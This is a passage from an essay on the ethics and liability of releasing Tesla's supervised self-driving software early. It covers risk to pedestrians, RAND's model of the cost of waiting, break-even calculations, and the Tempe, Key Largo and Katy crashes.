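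Companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. The US Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution, so the government might owe compensation for forcing companies to disclose them. Sharing video of a near miss also raises a privacy problem, because the video may show a pedestrian who never agreed to be filmed or to have the recording passed to other companies. Sharing counts of near misses or anonymized reconstructions instead would reduce that problem.

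The proposal would also need changes to work for FSD. If customers took over once every 100 miles, 600 million miles of driving a month would produce 6 million takeovers, many of them probably for trivial reasons. Tesla would have to share a sample or select the dangerous cases, and an outsider should be able to check the selection.

Data sharing can't replace consent, though its supporters sometimes suggest it can, because people learn what happened to them without having been asked first. It does give the public something in return for the risk, and it lets officials make an informed decision on people's behalf.

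### Pedestrians and the balance of risk and benefit

FSD users get a more relaxing trip, and seat belts and airbags help protect them in a crash. Tesla gets training data and about $87 million a month in subscription fees. Pedestrians get neither the convenience nor the money, and they have no such protection. Goedicke and colleagues regard this mismatch between public risk and private benefit as a problem of justice.

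Mollen describes two ways of weighing such risks, both from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Under the first, an activity is acceptable if its total benefits to everyone outweigh its total risks. Under the second, each person's risk must be outweighed by benefits to that same person. Suppose that over a certain distance FSD cut injuries to people in cars from 100 to 50 but raised injuries to pedestrians from 20 to 30. Total injuries would fall from 120 to 80, so the activity would pass the first test, but it would fail the second for someone who walks everywhere.

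Requiring a benefit for each person is too strict for most activities, since a delivery van doesn't benefit everyone it passes. A more workable standard is that the new technology shouldn't make the road more dangerous for people outside the car. Monash University's submission *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles* similarly argues that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once driverless cars pose less risk to third parties. The second claim goes too far for most people, but it is consistent with the first, because a pedestrian has as much reason to object to a dangerous human driver as to dangerous software.

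Waymo's cars have had far fewer crashes that injured cyclists than its benchmark for human drivers predicts. Waymo never got cyclists' individual consent, but this record can give them a reason to accept its cars based on their own safety.

Tesla could try to do the same by publishing injuries to pedestrians and cyclists per mile, with FSD on and off, on the same types of road. If FSD reduced these injuries, bystanders would have much less to complain about, even though nobody asked for their consent. If FSD increased them, people on foot would be less safe because of a convenience sold to drivers, and a warning on the car's screen could not make that fair.

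## Whether early release saves lives overall

Supporters of early release have an answer to the consent objection, which is that waiting would kill more people. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people.
2. Automated driving will eventually be much safer than human driving.
3. The miles customers drive with unfinished software bring that day closer.
4. The earlier arrival saves more lives than the unfinished software costs.
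5. No other route is as fast and does less harm.
6. Companies should therefore release the software early.

### Who makes the argument

Crashes killed 36,640 Americans in 2025, or about 100 a day. In *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*, the political economist Veronique de Rugy (2026) cites this toll and argues that delay prolongs the use of a technology that people will one day consider primitive. Her evidence comes from Waymo's driverless cars, though, so it is weaker support for the early release of a system that customers have to supervise.

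Elon Musk argued in the plan Tesla published in July 2016 that it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release simply for fear of bad press" or legal liability. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) calls it "morally indefensible" not to offer its systems to more people. In April 2026, Musk wrote on X that even if Tesla saved 90% of the million people who die on the world's roads each year, it would "still get sued for the 10% who did die". According to TeslaMagz, he conceded in the same post that the system wasn't perfect but called the work "the right thing to do". Electrek (2026) objected that Tesla had never released data to support a claim as large as 90%.

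In 2016, Musk said Autopilot was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, "when used correctly". If the same is true of FSD today, releasing it saves lives now, even if the miles customers drive don't speed up its development. But the published crash figures aren't enough to establish whether it is true. Many supporters therefore point to future benefits instead.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Selling AI* recounts that, after a fatal crash, Tesla said about 900,000 lives a year would be saved if cars worldwide were as safe as its own. In April 2026, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish regulators slides claiming that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives. Researchers quoted in Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) said this figure assumes that a Tesla using FSD replaces every vehicle in the United States, including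 freight trucks and motorcycles, and is at least seven times safer than each one. A sevenfold improvement would prevent six-sevenths of 36,640 deaths, or about 31,400, which is close to Tesla's figure. That might be what a finished technology could do once everyone had it, but it doesn't measure how many lives an early release saves.

### RAND's model of waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, is the most careful estimate of how waiting would affect road deaths. It compares allowing automated cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

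The model projects yearly road deaths with and without automated cars. Its inputs include how quickly people adopt automated cars, how safe the cars are at first and how fast they improve, whether older ones can be upgraded, how much extra driving automated cars cause, and how much safer ordinary cars become. The researchers ran the model with 500 combinations of these inputs.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

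| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Reaches about 90% better | By 2035 | At launch |
| Automated cars drive 80% of miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Over 15 years, releasing the cars sooner saved more lives in nearly all the conditions the researchers tried, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting saved about as many lives at best, and only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

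Most of this is persuasive. People replace their cars slowly, so a 20-year head start matters a lot even if the first models are only slightly better than a human. But the early-release scenario also has the technology reaching 90% five years before the waiting scenario does. The researchers assumed that cars improve faster when more people use them; they didn't find this by running the model. The model doesn't predict the pace of adoption or improvement, as Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. RAND's *Enemy of Good* (2017), an online tool for building scenarios, describes the forces behind adoption and improvement as "deeply uncertain".

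RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving startup, and said he had no influence on the work. The tool is public, so anyone who distrusts the authors can change its assumptions.

Extra driving can undo a small safety gain. David Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, gives the example of automated cars that are 20% safer per mile but increase total driving by 30%. Crashes would rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. If the cars were 10% safer, which is RAND's threshold, an 11% increase in driving would cancel the benefit. If they were 90% safer, people would have to drive ten times as much to cancel it.

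### Why the model doesn't cover FSD

RAND's permissive policy still requires the car to be safer than the average driver. If such cars did 5% of American driving and were 10% safer, about 183 fewer people would die each year, based on the 2025 death toll; if they were 10% more dangerous, deaths would rise by the same number. A safer car saves lives from the first day, so the case for releasing it hardly depends on whether customers' miles improve it. Releasing a more dangerous car causes additional deaths at first, and someone has to show that later safety gains will make up for them.

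Kalra and Groves were also studying cars that replace the driver. Groves mentions the familiar argument that such cars are never drunk, distracted or tired. A supervised system can't fully offer that benefit, because it needs a driver who is sober, alert and watching the road. The people who would gain most from automation may be the least able to supervise it. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old driver, who must pay attention throughout, according to the company's fine print.

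A supervised system may not follow RAND's path of steady improvement either. Drivers tend to watch less closely as the software gets better, so the car and driver together could improve much more slowly than the software, or get worse for a time.

A delay by Tesla might also lead to fewer extra deaths than a delay by the carmakers RAND imagined. Tesla installs the cameras and computer whether or not the owner uses FSD, so it could hold back the software and later send it to millions of cars at once. This would avoid much of the slow replacement of cars that makes the death toll from waiting so high in RAND's scenarios. It would work only if the finished software ran on the old computers, and it may not run on Hardware 3.

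### A break-even calculation

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that releasing unfinished software causes 20 extra deaths a year for three years, or 60 in all. Suppose too that the finished technology will save 1,000 lives a year, and that early release makes it arrive sooner. Bringing it forward by a full year would save 1,000 people who would otherwise have died while waiting. To save 60, early release has to bring it forward by:

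60 ÷ 1,000 = 0.06 years, or about 22 days

The same sum works if the benefit builds up gradually, provided that early release moves the whole process forward. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Extra deaths | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 22 days |
| 200 extra deaths a year instead of 20 | 600 | 219 days |
| 10 years of unfinished software instead of 3 | 200 | 73 days |
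| 100 lives saved a year instead of 1,000 | 60 | 219 days |
| 10,000 lives saved a year instead of 1,000 | 60 | 2 days |

The argument appeals to people because these thresholds are low. Even with ten times as many deaths, early release would break even if it shortened the project by only about seven months, and the project has already taken more than a decade. However, making all three unfavorable changes at once raises the break-even point to 20 years.

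However, a low threshold doesn't show that anyone has passed it. With the original inputs, early release leads to 940 fewer deaths overall if it brings the technology forward by one year, 33 more if it brings it forward by ten days, and 60 more if it saves no time. If a bad crash led to restrictions that delayed the technology by 30 days, there would be about 142 more deaths overall.

Uncertainty about the benefit also raises the threshold. Philip Koopman, in Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Driving*, objects that companies weigh harm now against "only the hope of future benefit". He notes that ordinary cars are also getting safer, so the eventual gain may be smaller than a comparison with today's average car suggests. If the chance of ever saving those 1,000 lives a year were only one in four, the break-even speed-up in the example would rise from 22 days to 88.

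### Whether customers' miles speed things up

The best argument for the third premise is that customers encounter rare faults far more often than test cars do. In the spring of 2026, customers were driving roughly 600 million miles a month with FSD. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would cover about 1.8 million miles a month. If a fault appears once in 10 million miles, customers would encounter it about 60 times a month and the test cars about twice a year. A single fault that rare may not matter much, but a thousand of them would together cause a failure about every 10,000 miles.

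Trained safety drivers couldn't replace 600 million miles of customer driving. At 25 mph, that distance takes 24 million hours, which is a month of full-time work for about 150,000 people.

But developers don't necessarily need customers to supervise the software to find rare situations. A mattress falls off a truck just as often in front of someone driving by hand, and a background trial can capture it. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019) describes how Tesla was already teaching its software from ordinary human driving. Background trials don't show how the software recovers from its own mistakes. Developers can study that in simulation and with safety drivers, though in far fewer real situations than customers encounter.

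Waymo took this other route. *Regulating TNCs* (2019), an economic study of ride-hailing, reports that safety drivers in Waymo's 2017 tests had to switch off the software for safety reasons once every 5,500 miles. The study called it "anyone's guess" when such cars would match human drivers. Liu and colleagues note that by early 2026 Waymo had opened its robotaxi service to the public in ten American cities. Its crash rates are well below human ones. Tesla's customers still have to supervise their cars' software, although they have driven billions of miles more than Waymo's cars.

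Waymo shows that a company can reach driverless operation without using customers as testers, at least in mapped areas. That doesn't prove Tesla would have progressed as quickly without them. Waymo uses more expensive sensors, and its task is easier because its cars don't have to work almost everywhere. Its approach also hasn't produced an automated car that people can own. If Tesla's cheaper design eventually spreads much faster, the miles driven by customers may have brought forward most of the benefit, even though Waymo went driverless first.

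Tesla's history suggests that a lack of miles wasn't always what held it back. In 2016, Musk expected worldwide regulatory approval to take about 6 billion miles of driving. The fleet was then covering 3 million miles a day, so reaching that total would have taken five and a half years. Customers have since driven more than 6 billion miles using FSD, and it still needs supervision. Two other obstacles were unrelated to mileage: engineers were busy with the robotaxi service, and Hardware 3 had limited memory bandwidth.

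The drop in FSD's collision rate on busy urban streets is some evidence on the other side, since one would expect it if Tesla were learning from its customers. But larger neural networks and better computers could also explain the drop. Tesla could separate these explanations by training a version of FSD without any clips from customers' supervised drives and measuring how much worse it performed in simulation and on a test track. The result wouldn't directly show how many days or years customer testing had taken off development, but it would be far better evidence than a count of miles.

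### Less harmful routes

A company can also release early with stricter driver monitoring. If that cut the extra deaths in the break-even example from 20 a year to 5, it would save 45 people over three years. Even if annoyed customers drove less and progress slowed, the stricter policy would be better unless it delayed the finished technology by more than 16 days. So someone who accepts the first four premises should still want to know why Tesla would relax its monitoring.

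In Safe Autonomy (2021), Koopman lists the idea that testing deaths are necessary among the industry's myths. He points out that SAE's road-testing standard, J3018, doesn't restrict the technology under test. He is right, but a company following the standard can't test its software on a million cars at once, which could make rare faults harder to find.

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an American group of people injured or bereaved in crashes, proposed releasing automated vehicles in stages. Before full commercial release, the vehicles would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and never worse than human drivers in any operating environment. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026), whose author helped with the proposal and endorses it, presents supervised pilots as its answer to RAND's argument. Systems that are, for example, two or four times safer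 than human drivers could operate in these pilots while they improve.

That keeps some of the benefit of early use, but it would still hold back a system that was 10% or even 40% safer than human drivers. In RAND's model, delaying such systems leads to more deaths. The "never worse" rule is also hard to apply, because small areas have too few serious crashes to measure. Changing Lanes suggests judging each area by more common events, including injuries, insurance claims and traffic violations.

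Zipper argues that roads can be made safer without automation. Narrower traffic lanes, automatic cameras and devices that stop drivers from speeding already reduce crashes, he says, and many cost very little. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has robotaxis. Zipper acknowledges that cities can take these measures and allow automated cars as well, but he worries that politicians will use the promise of automation as an excuse to put off unpopular changes. If they do, any estimate of whether early release saves lives should include the deaths caused by that delay.

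### Backlash and competition

Kalra, who co-wrote work that people cite in support of early release, didn't quite recommend it herself. She told RAND that a backlash against a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could "grind the industry to a halt" and cause the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right time to release the cars was probably when they were somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect.

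If early release in the example also carried a 10% chance of a backlash that delayed the finished technology by two years, the average delay would be 0.2 years. That delay would cause 200 deaths, more than three times the 60 direct deaths. To offset all 260 deaths, early release would have to bring the finished technology forward by about 95 days.

The self-driving industry has held up better than Kalra feared. Cruise's 2023 crash helped end the company, but Waymo kept expanding, and FSD subscriptions have grown despite years of publicity about fatal Tesla crashes. A backlash may fall mainly on the company responsible, especially if it hid what happened. Companies still have reason to worry about public opinion. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites a survey in which 60% of motorists said they were afraid of self-driving cars, and describes attempts to burn test vehicles in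 Texas.

Competition pushes companies toward early release whether or not it saves lives. Tesla is trying to win back customers in Europe, where Chinese carmakers are gaining ground, and has said European approval of FSD is key to its sales growth there. Koopman argues that common safety standards would prevent companies from cutting corners to reach the market first. Competition also has benefits, since it lowers prices and speeds up engineering.

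If five companies each release unfinished software and each causes 60 extra deaths, the total is 300. The benefit of 1,000 lives saved a year still counts only once, because two companies can't both save the same person from the same crash. To offset the 300 deaths, the companies together would have to bring the technology forward by about 110 days. Since Waymo's service is already expanding, each new company also has to show what its own early release adds.

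### Trading some lives for others

Early release may kill people who would otherwise have lived, even if total deaths fall. Suppose human drivers would have killed 100 people on certain roads, and the software kills 60. If 20 of those 60 would have survived with a human driving, the software has saved 60 people and killed 20 others. The journalist Zachary Mider raised this possibility about Autopilot in 2019, writing that computers might be "killing a few drivers who otherwise would have lived" while saving many more, according to Axios' *Tesla is beta testing its Autopilot software using real customers*.

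Many people believe it is wrong to harm someone merely because others will benefit more. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the harm caused by delay as perhaps the strongest argument against slowing automation for the sake of ethics, but argues that maximizing the number of lives saved is only one view of what matters. It also cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's objection to making one group safer in ways that harm another.

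Supporters can reply that every road policy accepts some deaths in return for a benefit. A government knows that more people will die if it raises a speed limit, and that workers may die if it builds a new road to a hospital. Nobody knows in advance who the victims will be, so each person can ask whether the policy improves their own chances of survival. In the break-even example, 60 deaths among 340 million Americans is a risk of about one in 5.7 million each. Bringing the technology forward by a year would give each of them about a one in 340,000 chance of being saved, and most people would accept the risk for that chance.

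Early release is less worthwhile for a 90-year-old, who bears the risk now and may not live to see the benefit, or for someone who walks beside busy roads every day. If it doesn't speed up development, everyone has accepted a small risk for no benefit.

Supporters also say that a regulator who blocks a life-saving technology shares responsibility for the people who die waiting for it. Those victims are easy to overlook, and The Daily Herald's *Tesla's Autopilot may be 'unsafe at any speed'* (2024) reports that Musk has made a similar point about people who don't know that Autopilot saved them. The argument is strong once a system has been shown to save lives. Before then, drug testing is a better comparison. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* includes the reply that nobody would skip the trial of a new cancer drug just because patients will die of cancer while it runs. The post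 calls both arguments compelling.

The argument that early release saves lives is weakest when companies use it against the people they have harmed. Musk complained that Tesla would be sued for the 10% it failed to save, but some of those people might be alive if a human had been driving. A surgeon who has saved a thousand patients can still owe compensation to the family of one who died through the surgeon's carelessness.

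## Who is responsible when a supervised system crashes

Someone has to answer for the deaths a driving system causes, even if it prevents more deaths than it causes. When a supervised car kills somebody, the software and the person watching it have often both failed, so who is responsible depends partly on what "responsible" means.

People are causally responsible if the crash wouldn't have happened without something they did or failed to do. That can include people who did nothing wrong, such as the owner of a legally parked car. People are morally responsible if they deserve blame, which depends on what they knew and could reasonably have done. Civil responsibility determines who pays the victims, and criminal responsibility determines whom the state may punish. A crime generally requires both a wrongful act and a guilty mind, as Singh and Singh (2025) explain in *Criminal Liability in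 AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles*.

A jury in a civil case may have to divide fault into shares that add up to 100%, but moral blame has no fixed total. A driver who was looking at a phone is no less careless because the carmaker knew that drivers did this and let them continue.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that human operators can similarly protect a technology, by absorbing the blame when a system they only partly controlled goes wrong. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators made serious mistakes, but a control-room light had led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

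Level 2 systems create the same risk for drivers, because the driver is almost always the last person who could have prevented a crash. Investigators who look only at the final seconds will keep finding driver error, even if the manufacturer had years to make that error less likely.

Elish's idea of a crumple zone describes what happens when blame stops at the operator. Calling a driver a crumple zone can sound like an excuse if that person accepted a clear duty to watch the road and then chose to pick up a phone, but the idea still applies when the driver deserves the blame.

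It is unfair to blame the driver for a crash that someone supervising the system properly would not have had time to prevent. A driver who could have prevented the crash by supervising properly deserves blame, but the company may too, especially since the limits of human attention make such lapses predictable.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone at the wheel. The NTSB's 2019 report reconstructed what the software did.

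| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Lidar detects her, and the classification switches among "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The software labels her "unknown" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It labels her a bicycle in the car's path, recognizes the danger and begins a one-second pause |
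| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at about 39 mph |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

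Uber had added the one-second pause to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the danger and the safety driver a chance to respond. When it began, the car was traveling at about 43 mph and was roughly 22 meters from Herzberg. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, and she would have been much more likely to survive.

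Uber had disabled the car's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down toward the center console, and she looked up only about a second before the impact. The NTSB found that a television show had been streaming on her phone. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another phone. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash.

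The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its safety drivers poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. Months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Managers could review video of their drivers but rarely did. The agency also cited Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired.

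Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was the only person convicted, although the investigation found failures throughout the company. Her case closely fits Elish's description, even though she also failed at a job she could have done. Criminal law makes this outcome likely because prosecutors can point to one person who looked away, while knowledge of a design's dangers may be spread among dozens of employees.

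Singh and Singh describe a broader "natural probable consequence" model of criminal liability, under which someone who builds or programs an AI system could be liable as an accessory if a crime was a foreseeable result. A prosecutor could then have focused on whoever decided that the car should wait a second before braking. But if the model were applied loosely, it could make engineers afraid to work on any safety system that sometimes fails.

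### Key Largo, 2019

George McGee's crash led to a much fuller public examination of a carmaker's responsibility. On April 25, 2019, McGee was driving home in his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He was on the phone with an airline, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The details below come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

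Card Sound Road is a mostly unlit two-lane rural road. Autopilot limited its speed there to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car to 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

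McGee told the 911 operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking." He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that gave him about 11 seconds, which is plenty of time for an attentive driver to react.

The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the crash. At 62 mph, the car covers about 46 meters in that time but needs about 55 meters to stop, even if the driver brakes hard at once. The alert came too late for McGee to stop, even if he had been looking at the screen.

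Tesla's system had also recorded how McGee used it. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again. He had already had one strikeout on the day of the crash, and one more chime would have triggered another.

### Defects, warnings and foreseeable misuse

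Benavides' estate and Angulo sued Tesla under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. Florida has two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it.

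The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off roads it wasn't designed for, monitored drivers better and made the car brake for the obstacles it had detected. According to Tesla's manual, Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but McGee could still use it on Card Sound Road. General Motors already restricted Super Cruise to suitable roads, so an alternative design existed.

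*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, replies that these features weren't standard in 2019. Florida law judges a product by the technology available when the company made it. The Chamber also warns that braking for objects outside the lane would produce more false alarms, which could cause rear-end crashes. Tesla (2025) told the trial court that no car in the world could have prevented the crash.

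This reply is strong against the braking claim but much weaker against the monitoring claim. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts. Tesla's software already counted strikeouts, so a longer lockout would have needed no new sensor. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might still have driven that night and dropped his phone. But with Autosteer disabled, he would have had to steer for himself and might not have felt free to reach for it.

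The plaintiffs also claimed that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. A manufacturer has no duty to warn of obvious dangers, and looking away from the road at 62 mph is obviously dangerous. It is less obvious that pressing the accelerator can stop the car from braking while it continues to steer. Tesla did display a visual alert about this 66 seconds before the crash. According to Stempel (2025), the judge let the claim go to trial partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. Tesla says McGee never read the manual, so a clearer one probably wouldn't have helped him.

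Both kinds of claim depend on foreseeable misuse, meaning misuse that the maker could reasonably predict. The law doesn't require a foolproof product. The Chamber argues that almost any safety feature will embolden a few reckless people, and that making Tesla pay for their behavior would be an "innovation tax". But Tesla had evidence of this kind of misuse, because its own system had detected McGee's inattention 23 times.

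McGee's testimony supported both sides. He knew that he was responsible for stopping at stop signs and that Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving, but he also believed that Autopilot would stop for a parked car. The judge didn't treat his admission of fault as deciding the case, because someone can understand the rules for using a system and still trust it too much. A crash can have several legal causes, as long as each is substantial.

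### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million. Benavides' estate was awarded $19.5 million of Tesla's share and Angulo $23.1 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the total to about $243 million.

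It mattered that the victims were bystanders. If McGee, the driver, had sued over his own injuries and a jury had divided the fault the same way, with one-third assigned to Tesla, he would have received nothing in most states. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the Teslas' drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

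Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it, Reuters reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

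Tesla's best chance may be to reduce the punitive damages. Florida generally caps them at three times compensatory damages. The trial court based the cap on the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which allows up to $387 million. If the appeals court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the cap falls to about $128 million and the total award to about $170 million. Tesla argues that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of that share, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

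Tesla also wants to eliminate the punitive damages. In 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to allow them in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, reasoning that the features were state of the art and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. That precedent could help Tesla avoid punitive damages, but it wouldn't by itself overturn the finding that Autopilot was defective.

### Katy, 2026

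On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, went straight through an intersection where the road ended and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police that he had been using the driver-assistance system. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he also said he had passed out.

Three days later, NHTSA opened a special crash investigation. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy wrote that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and reached 73 mph. He said the pedal was still down after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026).

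The NTSB largely confirmed Tesla's account in July. According to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had turned on FSD but overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Fortune (2026) took this to suggest that the software wasn't to blame. That is probably right, but the findings are preliminary and the NTSB hasn't determined the probable cause.

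It also isn't clear why the driver pressed the pedal. The Next Web reported that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", so he may have wanted the car to go faster. Or he may have confused the pedals or, if his account is true, lost consciousness with his foot on the accelerator. How much blame he deserves depends heavily on which of these happened, but the car's data might look much the same in each case.

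### When an override ends the maker's responsibility

In both Tesla crashes, the driver was pressing the accelerator. Tesla told the court in the Key Largo case that no other car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" Drivers need to be able to override the software, for example to get clear of a railroad crossing. But sometimes the software would have handled the danger the same way without the override.

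| | Key Largo | Katy |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autopilot | FSD (Supervised) |
| Accelerator | No more than 20% | 100% |
| Speed | 62 mph in a 45 mph zone | Over 70 mph in a 30 mph zone |
| Effect of the override | The car kept steering, but the two sides dispute which other functions stayed on | The NTSB hasn't said which functions stayed on |
| Likely outcome without it | The car probably still runs the stop sign, more slowly | The car probably slows and turns |

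The driver's override seems to have caused the Katy crash. Tesla designed FSD to handle residential streets, and ordinarily it would have slowed down and made the turn. Unless the investigation finds a fault in the pedal or the software, the driver's action was far more dangerous than what the software would have done.

In the Key Largo case, Tesla argued that McGee overrode Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, and that no 2019 car could have stopped for the Tahoe. These arguments partly conflict. If no 2019 car could have stopped, pressing the accelerator didn't prevent Autopilot from stopping. It did make the crash worse, since a car at 62 mph has almost twice the kinetic energy of one at 45 mph. But the plaintiffs also complained that Autopilot worked on that road and made McGee feel he could look away, and Tesla can't answer that by pointing to his light press on the accelerator.

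Under a fair rule, an override would end the maker's responsibility only for what the driver has knowingly taken over. The maker would remain responsible for functions that are still running, for monitoring the driver, and for reasonable safeguards against foreseeable mistakes. If every override or shutdown ended all responsibility, a company could escape liability by designing its software to hand back control just before a crash.

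The same rule leaves some questions open about the Katy crash. If the driver passed out, investigators should ask whether the car detected it and how it responded. They could also ask whether a car whose cameras can detect a house ahead should allow full acceleration toward it. At an average of 5 m/s², a car goes from 30 mph to 73 mph in about four seconds, so a safeguard would have little time to distinguish a medical emergency from a deliberate command. The override alone doesn't settle the engineering question of whether a reasonable design could do that.

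Any such rule also requires trustworthy records. In October 2025, Judge Bloom imposed sanctions on Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek. The company had assured the plaintiffs that there was no such crash data, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve it. Tesla points out that before the trial, the court had rejected a claim that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. German law requires cars with automated driving functions to record when those functions switch on or off, according to Singh and Singh. Supervised systems need a similar record, and the victims' experts should be able to read it without the manufacturer's help.

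### What settlements hide

Few crash cases against Tesla reach a jury. Courts dismiss many of them and Tesla settles others, as Fortune (2025) reported before the Benavides trial. A driver named Huang died when his Tesla hit a highway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone, and that case settled just before trial for an undisclosed sum. McGee settled separately with the victims, also on undisclosed terms.

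A settlement gets money to a family sooner and spares them the risk of losing. But the public usually doesn't learn the amount, no jury divides the fault, and internal documents may stay sealed. A large payment could mean the company expected to lose, or merely that it wanted to avoid publicity. Cases that reach a verdict are an unrepresentative sample, because companies have a reason to settle the ones that look worst for them. Tesla, for example, won an early Autopilot trial in which the driver had been drinking.

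The Benavides case went to trial only because Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025). That is about a quarter of the eventual award. Had Tesla known the award in advance, refusing would have made financial sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below about 25%. Because Tesla refused, the public learned about the 23 strikeouts.

Tesla has already been sued over the Katy crash, according to a Transport Topics headline. If the case settles, the NTSB's final report may be the only full public account of what happened.

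### Makers that accept liability

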